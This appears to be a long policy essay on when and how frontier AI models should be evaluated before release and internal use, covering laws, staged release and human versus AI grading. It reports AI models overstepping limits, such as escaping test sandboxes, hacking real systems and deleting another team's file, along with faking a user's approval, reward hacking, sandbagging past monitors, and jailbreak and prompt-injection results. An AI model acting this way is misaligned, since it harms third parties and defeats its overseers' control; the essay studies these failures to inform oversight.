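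Users can complain about a filter they can see, but Anthropic had also placed hidden limits on the help that Fable 5 would give with AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company withdrew them after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". While the limits were hidden, a customer who got poor test results could not have known whether the model was weak or restricted. Whether or not a law requires testing of small changes, it could require developers to disclose every filter that alters or weakens an answer.

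### Where the law draws the line

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Before deploying a "new or substantially modified" model of this size, a developer must publish a report on its abilities, its limitations and the results of safety assessments. The act does not define "substantially modified", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

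Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Later work by the original developer, including further tuning, does not create a new model.

| Change | California | European guidelines |
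|---|---|---|
| New large training run | New report | New model |
| Developer tunes its own model further | New report if the change is "substantial" | Same model, existing duties continue |
| New filter, same weights | Probably no new report | Same model |
| Another company tunes away the refusals | Probably nothing | Nothing, unless it uses over a third of the original computing |

The European threshold is clear, and a company can check in advance whether it applies, but any ordinary tuning falls far below it. Suppose a company takes a model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10^26 operations, and tunes it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over the examples takes about 6 × 10^19 operations. The threshold is 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than 500,000 times as many. Tuning on those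 10,000 examples could be enough to remove the model's refusals, and the company would have no duties under the guidelines for doing it.

California's wording could cover a small change with large effects, but it refers to a modified model, and a filter is arguably not part of the model. On that reading, Anthropic could have returned Fable 5 with no new classifier, or a much weaker one, without having to publish a new report, though it did publish a long account. A regulator could read "substantially modified" more broadly, but developers will not know until one does.

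Both laws are based on what the developer did to the model, but a rule could instead be based on the effect. The developer would run a fixed set of tests after every change, including changes to filters and instructions, and a large enough shift in the results would trigger a full evaluation. Mercor's comparison is roughly this kind of check, and it picked up a change that neither law clearly covers. This rule would still miss changes in behaviour that the tests did not measure, and a developer that knew the tests could tune its model to them.

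### Models at work inside the company

A requirement that applies at release does not cover what a model does before then, and developers now use their unreleased models heavily. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal code a hundredfold in six months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use their best models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

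In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents with such models. In one, an unreleased model that had attracted attention in May for its mathematics was told to keep some test results private, but it got onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI took the model out of internal use, improved its safeguards and then put it back. The public learned of this at least ten weeks after it happened.

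The other was the break-in at Hugging Face that made OpenAI pause some of its training. It involved a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards removed and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. During a hacking test, they left OpenAI's isolated environment and got into a Hugging Face database that contained the answers to the test. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* adds that OpenAI's models also compromised systems belonging to the Australian and Canadian governments.

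Approving the public version of Sol would not have prevented the break-in, because the break-in involved a version that OpenAI never meant to sell. Testers need such versions to find out what a model can do, so the evaluation itself can create the danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the break-in was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not even passengers.

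A model may also have weaker controls inside the company than outside. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". One reason is that staff need to study the model, and another is that a filter that blocks security work would hinder the company's own security team. But a model that runs for hours on internal systems, with access to code and computing power, has more opportunity to do damage than one answering questions in a chat window.

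California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and the largest must send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office every three months. New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same words. Transformer points out that California's law sets no minimum standard for the summaries, that the public cannot read them, and that a single adviser in the office reviews them. It also cites Mackenzie Arnold, an AI policy specialist, as saying that the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not have been a reportable incident under either law or the similar one in Illinois.

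### Partners, subscribers and downloads

The next step outward is usually access for selected partners. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Whether this counts as a release depends on the purpose of the definition. California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. Glasswing therefore counts as deployment under SB 53, but lending a model to an outside tester mainly for evaluation does not. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* does not count Glasswing as public deployment, on the grounds that limited access probably lacks most of the benefits, such as letting society see what the models can do.

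A rule meant to prevent harm should probably require some checks before partners get access to a model, because a partner can misuse the model or lose control of its account. But the rule cannot reasonably require everything it would before a public launch. Partners find problems that the developer has missed, and a staged release depends on giving them access before testing is complete.

Most people use "release" to mean paid access through an app or an API. The developer keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can switch the service off. Anthropic did so on 12 June, when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not immediately check which users were foreign nationals. Withdrawal can't undo an attack or take back answers that a rival has saved to train its own model, and it leaves customers without a product they may have built on. Still, the developer can correct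 a mistake at this stage within hours, so a regulator could reasonably accept some uncertainty.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it. Anyone who has copied the weights can run them without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can train the refusals away. A jailbreak that Anthropic could block on a hosted model with a new classifier would keep working on every downloaded copy. Evaluators of an open-weight model therefore have to test what it can do with its refusals removed, because some users will remove them. The developer can still release such a model in stages, by offering it first as a hosted service and publishing the weights later.

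AI Frontiers accepts that a developer may be unable to withdraw open weights but still argues for openness. It describes managing risk as a shared task that a few companies cannot accomplish alone by restricting access. Open models also limit what a gate on closed ones can achieve. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading American closed ones. If a gate kept a dangerous ability out of closed models but not open ones, it would delay the danger by about four months.

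### Checks that come before release

METR objects to relying on tests before public deployment because three dangers can arise before there is any product to test. Someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse a model in secret, and a model may pursue goals its developers did not intend, perhaps by sabotaging the research it is helping with.

AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* traces the habit of testing at release to ordinary products, where it makes sense because a faulty brake line doesn't endanger the public until the car is on a public road. The analogy fails for a model that can reach other people's computers before its developer releases it.

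METR said that testing models before release is probably necessary and can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime. It also wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, secure the weights, monitor internal use, and at a minimum test for dangerous abilities before staff use the model widely. Some of the risk begins before that last test, because someone can steal the weights as long as the company keeps them, even if it stops using the model.

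OpenAI's blocking evaluations for Astra show that a check before wide internal use is practical, at least when the developer runs it. Writing such a check into law is difficult because internal use has no launch day. Researchers try out half-trained snapshots, then one team uses the model, then several teams do. A law could require the check once a certain number of staff use the model, or once the model may act without a person approving each step, but companies would probably arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

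AI Futures Notes goes further and argues that requiring evaluation only before public release could do harm. In its account, an internal model that has acquired bad goals, or that serves a few people in the company, can pass those goals on to the successor it helps build. By the time testers examine the successor, it may be able to appear safe, and commercial pressure to release it will be strong. Delaying public models while internal ones keep improving also leaves everyone else knowing less about what is coming. The company was using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and the public still did not have access to it four months later.

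The author is tentative about this argument, and admits that public access helps criminals in the short term and helps rival developers speed up their own research. The argument also depends on how soon AI can do most AI research by itself. But it exposes a weakness in the simplest version of the proposed rule. If the law forbids a company from selling an untested model but lets the company use it, the company has a reason to keep more of its AI for internal use.

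### Tying research use to public release

One way to close the gap is to bar AI companies from using unreleased models in their own research and development, as Brinton proposes in *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Using a METR chart of Anthropic's models, Brinton found that between late February and late September the best internal model averaged about five points ahead of the best public one on the chart's capability index. Brinton does not think the rule would slow development enough on its own, but considers it a clear policy that would not hurt the companies' revenue much.

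The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues for a similar rule with a delay, under which no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for 90 days. If either rule were combined with a pre-release gate, a model that failed its evaluation could not be released, and so could not be used for research. The gate would then cover the internal use that worries METR, without anyone having to define when that use begins.

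One objection is that some models may be too dangerous for the public. Patel replies that a company which cannot trust its monitors to stop a stranger from making a weapon should not trust them to watch a model that is building the next one. This is persuasive about models with bad goals, but less so about people with bad goals. A company can vet its limited number of employees, while a public model has to withstand anyone who tries to misuse it, so a model could be safe enough for the staff and still too dangerous for everybody else.

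Another objection is that public release would give rivals, including foreign ones, the best models. Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to do advanced AI research, but that would weaken the proposal. For 90 days the public would learn how the model handles tasks such as writing letters and fixing websites, but nothing about how it behaves in the research it is about to do inside the company. Patel also considers the release of Fable enough to allow the use of Mythos. The two share the same weights, but outside testers in June could not get past Fable's safeguards to measure the underlying model.

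A company could also satisfy the rule by releasing a model at a price that hardly anyone would pay. Because research would have to wait for release, the rule would give the company a new reason to hurry its safety tests. This makes the rule riskier if releases don't need independent approval.

Giving outsiders access to the internal models would be less drastic than releasing them to everyone. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests that this would discourage companies from racing to automate their research, because competitors would have the intermediate models too. Access would also let safety teams elsewhere examine a model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. But it would give every competitor the model's research abilities, which could speed up the whole field.

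According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after finishing any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, staff may use the model for security and safety research if Anthropic judges it safe to use internally. The aim is to give human researchers time to study a new model before it influences the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

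Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the wait took place, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety research and what counts as making models more capable. The second problem is harder to fix, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more capable in general, so a company could honestly put the same project in either category. The two-week wait is also short, and it doesn't end with a pass-or-fail test. Amodei's proposed law would address some of these problems by requiring a risk assessment when a company starts training a frontier model and again when it starts using one internally, and by letting a regulator lengthen the wait.

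## What it means for people to have evaluated a model

A waiting period helps only if someone studies the model during it, and AI now does much of the studying. A law requiring human evaluation before release would have to specify how much of the work people must do themselves.

### Four degrees of human involvement

The most direct way for people to evaluate a model is to read what it writes and judge it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how experienced staff talk to each new model before launch to see whether its answers seem right. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks".

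People can also write tests that machines run and grade. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 this way for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Anthropic built 110 settings containing these attacks, ran each one ten times, and used a program to check whether the attack had worked. With extra protections off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. Staff confirmed by hand that the successful attacks were all in low-severity scenarios, but did not need to read the other attempts.

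AI can also do the testing and the grading while people check samples. In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, an older model, Mythos 5, ran about 4,100 sessions, in which it played the users and made up the output of tools. People had written by hand most of the roughly 2,100 scenarios used in these sessions. Mythos 5 also scored each transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. In the wider assessment of Mythos 5.1's behaviour, experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts.

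People are least involved when someone only signs a report that others have prepared. In practice, companies combine these methods. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its specialist teams wrote a report on the model's abilities and another internal team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, made the decision.

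A ban on releasing "models not evaluated by humans" could require people to judge the model's outputs, or only to be responsible for the evaluation.

| What people do | If people must judge the outputs | If people must be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Read the outputs | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write tests that machines run and grade | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Check samples of tests that AI ran and graded | Allowed if a sample is enough | Probably allowed |
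| Sign a report | Forbidden | Allowed on paper |

If people must judge outputs, a company could not rely on machine-graded tests alone, but it could comply by having just a few employees read a few hundred answers. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have satisfied the ban with or without this requirement, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

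Part of the cause was a change in training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals, to decide which answers to reward. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

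The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks and did well on prepared sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery as a problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch.

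OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It did not mention the testers' doubts, which OpenAI disclosed on 2 May in a longer account that described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was that OpenAI put more weight on the automated evaluations and A/B tests than on the vibe checks.

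The testers were right this time, but OpenAI did not say how often the testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Any change in tone can seem odd to someone who knows the old version. If testers have doubts about most updates, blocking every update they dislike would also stop many good ones.

The people who tried the update in the A/B test were human evaluators too, as were the users whose ratings helped to train it. They far outnumbered the expert testers, and they approved of the model. Unlike the users, the experts had a description of how the model should behave. OpenAI's published principles for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy. A law that requires only that people evaluate a model would not distinguish between liking an answer and checking it against a standard.

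Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even when the only evidence is people's impressions and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations, because it had expected this one to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. These changes would probably have caught the flattery, but a requirement for human evaluation alone would not have, because the people who noticed a problem had no power to stop the launch.

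### How much people can read

GPT-4o flattered people so often that users noticed within a weekend. People reading a model's responses are much less likely to catch rare failures.

Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if testers see no failures in *n* tests, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in their own patients.

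If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If a person needs a minute to read each one, that is 50,000 hours of reading, or a year's work for 25 people. Anthropic's system cards came out 24 days apart this summer, and finishing the reading in that time would take about 365 full-time readers. Reading the record of an agent that worked all night would also take far longer than a minute.

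If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had sent only one message a week, they would have sent about 3 million messages an hour. A failure that happens once in a million messages would then have had a 95% chance of happening in any given hour, and would have happened about 500 times a week. Heavy use can turn unlikely events into "eventual certainties", as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts it.

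The arithmetic also holds only if readers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, and testers need 6 million clean tests to reach the same conclusion. Testers must also agree on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many failures will occur in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. Its comparisons between models changed when the definition of failure covered garbled answers and missing refusals as well as harmful answers.

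Researchers have found ways to learn about rare failures from fewer tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to give a bad answer to each test question, even when that probability is tiny and no bad answer has appeared. It uses the highest probabilities to predict the worst that will turn up among the far larger number of questions that real users ask. The forecast depends on the test questions being similar to the real ones.

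Another method splits a rare failure into stages, an idea that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces to 1951. Suppose a dangerous action takes three steps, and the model takes each step about once in 100 tries after completing the one before. The whole sequence would happen about once in a million tries, but testers can start the model at each stage and estimate each step's probability from a few thousand tries. They have to know the steps in advance, so this works better for a known kind of attack than for an unexpected one.

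Both methods need so many runs that machines have to do most of the work. A law that counted only human reading would leave out the best evidence about rare failures.

People who read only a sample of a model's responses can easily miss rare misbehaviour. Anthropic's automatic checks on internal use of Fable 5.1 found that it worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In one case it made up a quotation from a user to get past a check that required the user's approval for a deletion. Someone who read 300 responses at random would have had at most a 3% chance of seeing a workaround. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing, because some behaviours are too rare to describe well from any feasible number of test sessions.

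### AI as tester and grader

An AI grader can read 3 million transcripts. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand, people can check those 3,000 in 50 hours, instead of spending 50,000 hours reading them all. The greater risk is that it misses failures. Suppose staff read 300 of the transcripts that the grader passed and find nothing wrong. By the same rule, up to 1% of the transcripts it passed, or nearly 30,000, could still contain a failure.

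Testers can read a sample of transcripts to check that a grader is broadly reliable, but they learn little about rare failures this way. They could learn more by planting known failures among the transcripts. If the grader caught all 300 planted failures, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of failures of that kind, but it might still miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

Graders can also be biased. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them, which no Claude model since Opus 4.7 had done. This did not affect the audit of Mythos 5.1, because Mythos 5 was the judge. Such leniency would matter less when comparing Claude models with one another, since all of them would benefit, than when comparing Claude with other companies' models or deciding whether a model meets a fixed standard. Anthropic says its audit scores are useful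 mainly for comparisons. The judge scores every transcript on every kind of behaviour, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for sexual content, which makes the averages hard to interpret by themselves.

An AI tester that is weaker than the model it tests can miss ways to cheat that the stronger model finds. During the training of Mythos 5.1, some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and the training rewarded it for guessing common ones. Anthropic had tried such tasks on older models, which were not capable enough to find some of the ways to cheat. Staff discovered the problem by reading what the model had done, then wrote a test for it and found that every Claude model they tried guessed passwords in 100% of runs. Anthropic concluded that about half of its computer-use tasks encouraged cheating or left room for it, and removed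 them from later training. It has since found that weaker models can find more of the ways to cheat if they get much more computing power.

This is a good reason to have people read at least a few transcripts. Human readers can notice a type of problem that nobody had written a test for, and machines can then measure how common it is. According to Anthropic, automatic graders often could not determine whether an action in these tasks counted as cheating.

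Real people also make better test subjects than simulated ones. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on two scenarios, high enough to suggest a serious ability to manipulate. But Claude played all the targets, and Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because a simulated user cannot show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a false belief afterwards. A model may also suspect that a simulated setting is a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models.

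For some work, only experts can find the mistakes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from Anthropic's November biology exercise, in which people used the model to plan difficult research. Of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Participants could tell that the model saved them time, but it took specialists to judge whether the plans would work.

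Expert reviewers also miss things, as human code reviewers did with the Claude Code bug that made the tool forget its earlier reasoning. In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems. It acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could influence its own tests this way, and that hurried teams may accept code they do not fully understand. Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. The model had helped repair some of the evaluations behind that finding, so their results should count for less than results from software it had not worked on.

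By September, Anthropic was also using AI to check its reporting. It gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of its assessment of Mythos 5.1, along with access to many internal discussions, and published the model's review. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate but left out two observations by outside partners and some gaps in the audit that staff had discussed. Anthropic replied that it needed the partners' permission to describe the observations, and that the main gap concerned behaviours too rare to test for. The review gave readers information they would not otherwise have had, although Anthropic had trained the reviewer, written its instructions and decided to publish the result.

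### What a signature adds

A law could allow all this automation and still require a person to sign off on the result. People disagree about whether the signature would add any knowledge about the model, give the public someone to hold responsible, or do neither.

Human judgment can provide evidence when tests can't settle a question. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic had set for ruling out a dangerous level of skill at AI research, so the benchmarks were no longer enough. The company asked 16 employees whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. None thought it could with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with good enough software around it. Their opinions were useful evidence because they knew both the job and the model, but there were only 16 of them, and they worked for the company that wanted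 to release it. Anthropic called such assessments difficult and subjective, and also prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage so that it would not have to rely on them.

thezvi describes Anthropic's decisions about its risk thresholds as "a function of vibes", while accepting that most of them turn out well. The main complaint is that outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed the company's mind. One of the thresholds for Mythos 5.2 was whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's own progress. According to thezvi, the estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold. The day after the release, it disclosed in an update to its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models. A signature adds little knowledge to a decision like this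 unless the signer has written down beforehand which numbers would mean no.

A signature creates accountability even if the signer knows no more than the testers, because it gives regulators, courts and the public a particular person to question. In its two accounts of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI does not say who decided to go ahead despite the testers' doubts. If the law had required that person to record the objections and answer them in writing, the doubts would have been on file before the launch rather than in a blog post a week later. Having to write the answer might also have made that person think harder about it.

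The case against the signature is that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they could have known. An executive cannot read 3 million transcripts or check evaluation code that an AI wrote in a hurry, so an executive who signs is mostly vouching for other people's work. After a disaster, the signer might take the blame for a failure that nobody could have found, while the company treated the matter as closed. Executives who fear this could ask for longer reports without asking for better tests. The signature could then add as little as outside approval boards did in DORA's surveys.

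Sign-off by someone inside the company also means the company is judging itself. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford, who gave Anthropic credit for publishing so much about its use of the model to test itself but added that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". Wildeford wanted independent evaluators with real authority, and there are currently too few of them.

The signature would be more useful if the law specified what the signer has to confirm. This could include how many transcripts people read and how they chose them, how many planted failures the AI grader caught, which parts of the evaluation the model itself worked on, and what the testers objected to. An executive can check statements like these without reading the transcripts, and a regulator can punish a false one.

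## What the tests would have to show

An executive can vouch for a set of tests only if the law specifies which tests it means. No law yet sets out all the checks a model must pass before release, but developers and government testers already run most of the checks that such a law would need. These checks form a sequence of eight steps.

| Step | Question | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the version | Which system exactly is up for approval? | Both |
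| 2. Test dangerous abilities | What could the model do with its safeguards removed? | The public |
| 3. Attack the safeguards | How hard is it to get past them? | The public |
| 4. Test conduct | Does the model deceive, cheat or exceed its instructions? | Both |
| 5. Check security | Could someone steal the weights, or could the model reach systems it shouldn't? | The public |
| 6. Run regression tests | Does the new version still do what the old one did? | Customers |
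| 7. Write the reasons | Why do these results justify a release? | The public |
| 8. Release in stages | What goes wrong in real use, and can the developer undo it? | Both |

The order matters because testers cannot judge how strong the safeguards need to be until they know what the model could do without them.

### Three arguments that a model is safe

The tests of abilities, safeguards and conduct support different claims. Stelling and colleagues distinguish these claims in their account of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. An inability argument is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

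To support an inability argument about breaking into a company's network, for example, testers remove the model's refusals, give it good hacking tools, and check that it still fails. If the model succeeds, the developer needs a control argument, based on filters that block such requests and monitors that stop an agent in the middle of an attack. For an alignment argument, testers give the model an ordinary job, leave it an opportunity to break in somewhere, and see whether it does.

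An inability argument gives the widest protection, because someone who steals the weights cannot use an ability the model doesn't have. But it stops working as models improve. In November 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for arguing that a system has no offensive hacking abilities. By spring 2026, AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks, the second model to do so.

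A control argument fails if someone bypasses the safeguards or runs the weights without them. An alignment argument does not cover a criminal who asks for help, because a model with no harmful aims may still follow a harmful instruction. OpenAI had to rely on both arguments for GPT-6 Astra because it had rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity.

### Fixing the version

A test result applies only to the system tested. Before testing, the developer would record the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the tools the model can use and the settings that affect its answers. It could also publish a fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. A regulator could then check that the developer had released the model it tested.

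An incident at AISI shows why the configuration matters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they can do. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking test. Some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, and it failed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the scope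 of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AISI tested different configurations from the ones on sale. The rate of nine runs in 43 is therefore a poor forecast of what customers would see, but it is still evidence about the weights, which Mythos 5 shares with the public Fable 5.

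The record should also include how much computing power the testers let the model use on each task. Standard tests cap this amount, and AISI found that raising the cap changes a model's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. If the law let developers set the cap, a company could get a reassuring result by setting it too low.

The result of this step is either yes or no. Passing would show only which system the later results describe, not that the model is safe.

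### Dangerous abilities without safeguards

Testers look for dangerous abilities by giving the model tasks that stand in for the real harm. For hacking, they often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. They run the model without its safeguards, which Anthropic calls standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations.

Comparing a new model with those already available can help a regulator decide how much danger it would add. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, blocking a closed one prevents little harm. But if every developer compares its model with what rivals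 have already released, each release raises the level of risk that the next one can match. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies' policies, which measure risk relative to competitors, could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, because the testers used poor tools or gave up too early, or because it failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Monitors caught fewer than 11% of cases in which GPT-6 Astra sandbagged on OpenAI's instructions. Passing a safety test shows that the model did not complete these tasks with the help it was given, so a pass is more convincing when the testers tried hard and the model still fell well short.

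A safety margin helps because users may find better ways to use a model after its release. How long a margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. AISI reported in 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. A test result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

Biology has the clearest pass marks, because a developer can compare a model's score with human experts' scores. But the developer chooses the questions, the experts and the threshold. On one test, Astra scored below the experts until OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which put it above them.

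### Attacking the safeguards

If the model does have a dangerous ability, testers next find out how hard it is for an outsider to use it. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, try to get forbidden help from the product with its safeguards on.

The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions of this kind. In the latest, from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models and broke through in 2.8% of attempts (157,308 times), according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded even once, so the average success rate is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

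The tracker also reports how often a single attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, the rates were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, they were 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are low, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 24 attempts at a rate of 2.9%, and after 50 at a rate of 1.4%.

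Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a developer can ban an account after a few suspicious requests. Benchmarks do not account for these bans. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. An effective technique can also spread. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

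A more useful pass mark might be the time a skilled team needs to find a universal jailbreak, but developers, testers and regulators have not agreed on how many hours would be enough. A pass would show that bypassing the safeguards takes a certain amount of work, not that it is impossible. It would be irrelevant to an open-weight model, whose users can remove the safeguards.

Customers have their own reason to care about attacks, because a criminal may target the agent that handles their email. In Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, the hidden instructions described earlier, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company choosing a model to read messages from strangers would probably learn more from these figures than from any score for general ability.

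### Cheating, deception and acting beyond instructions

Safeguards against misuse do not help much if the model itself misbehaves while doing what looks like ordinary work. Testers look for this by giving an agent a task and an opportunity to do something it shouldn't.

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with a test of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

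| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
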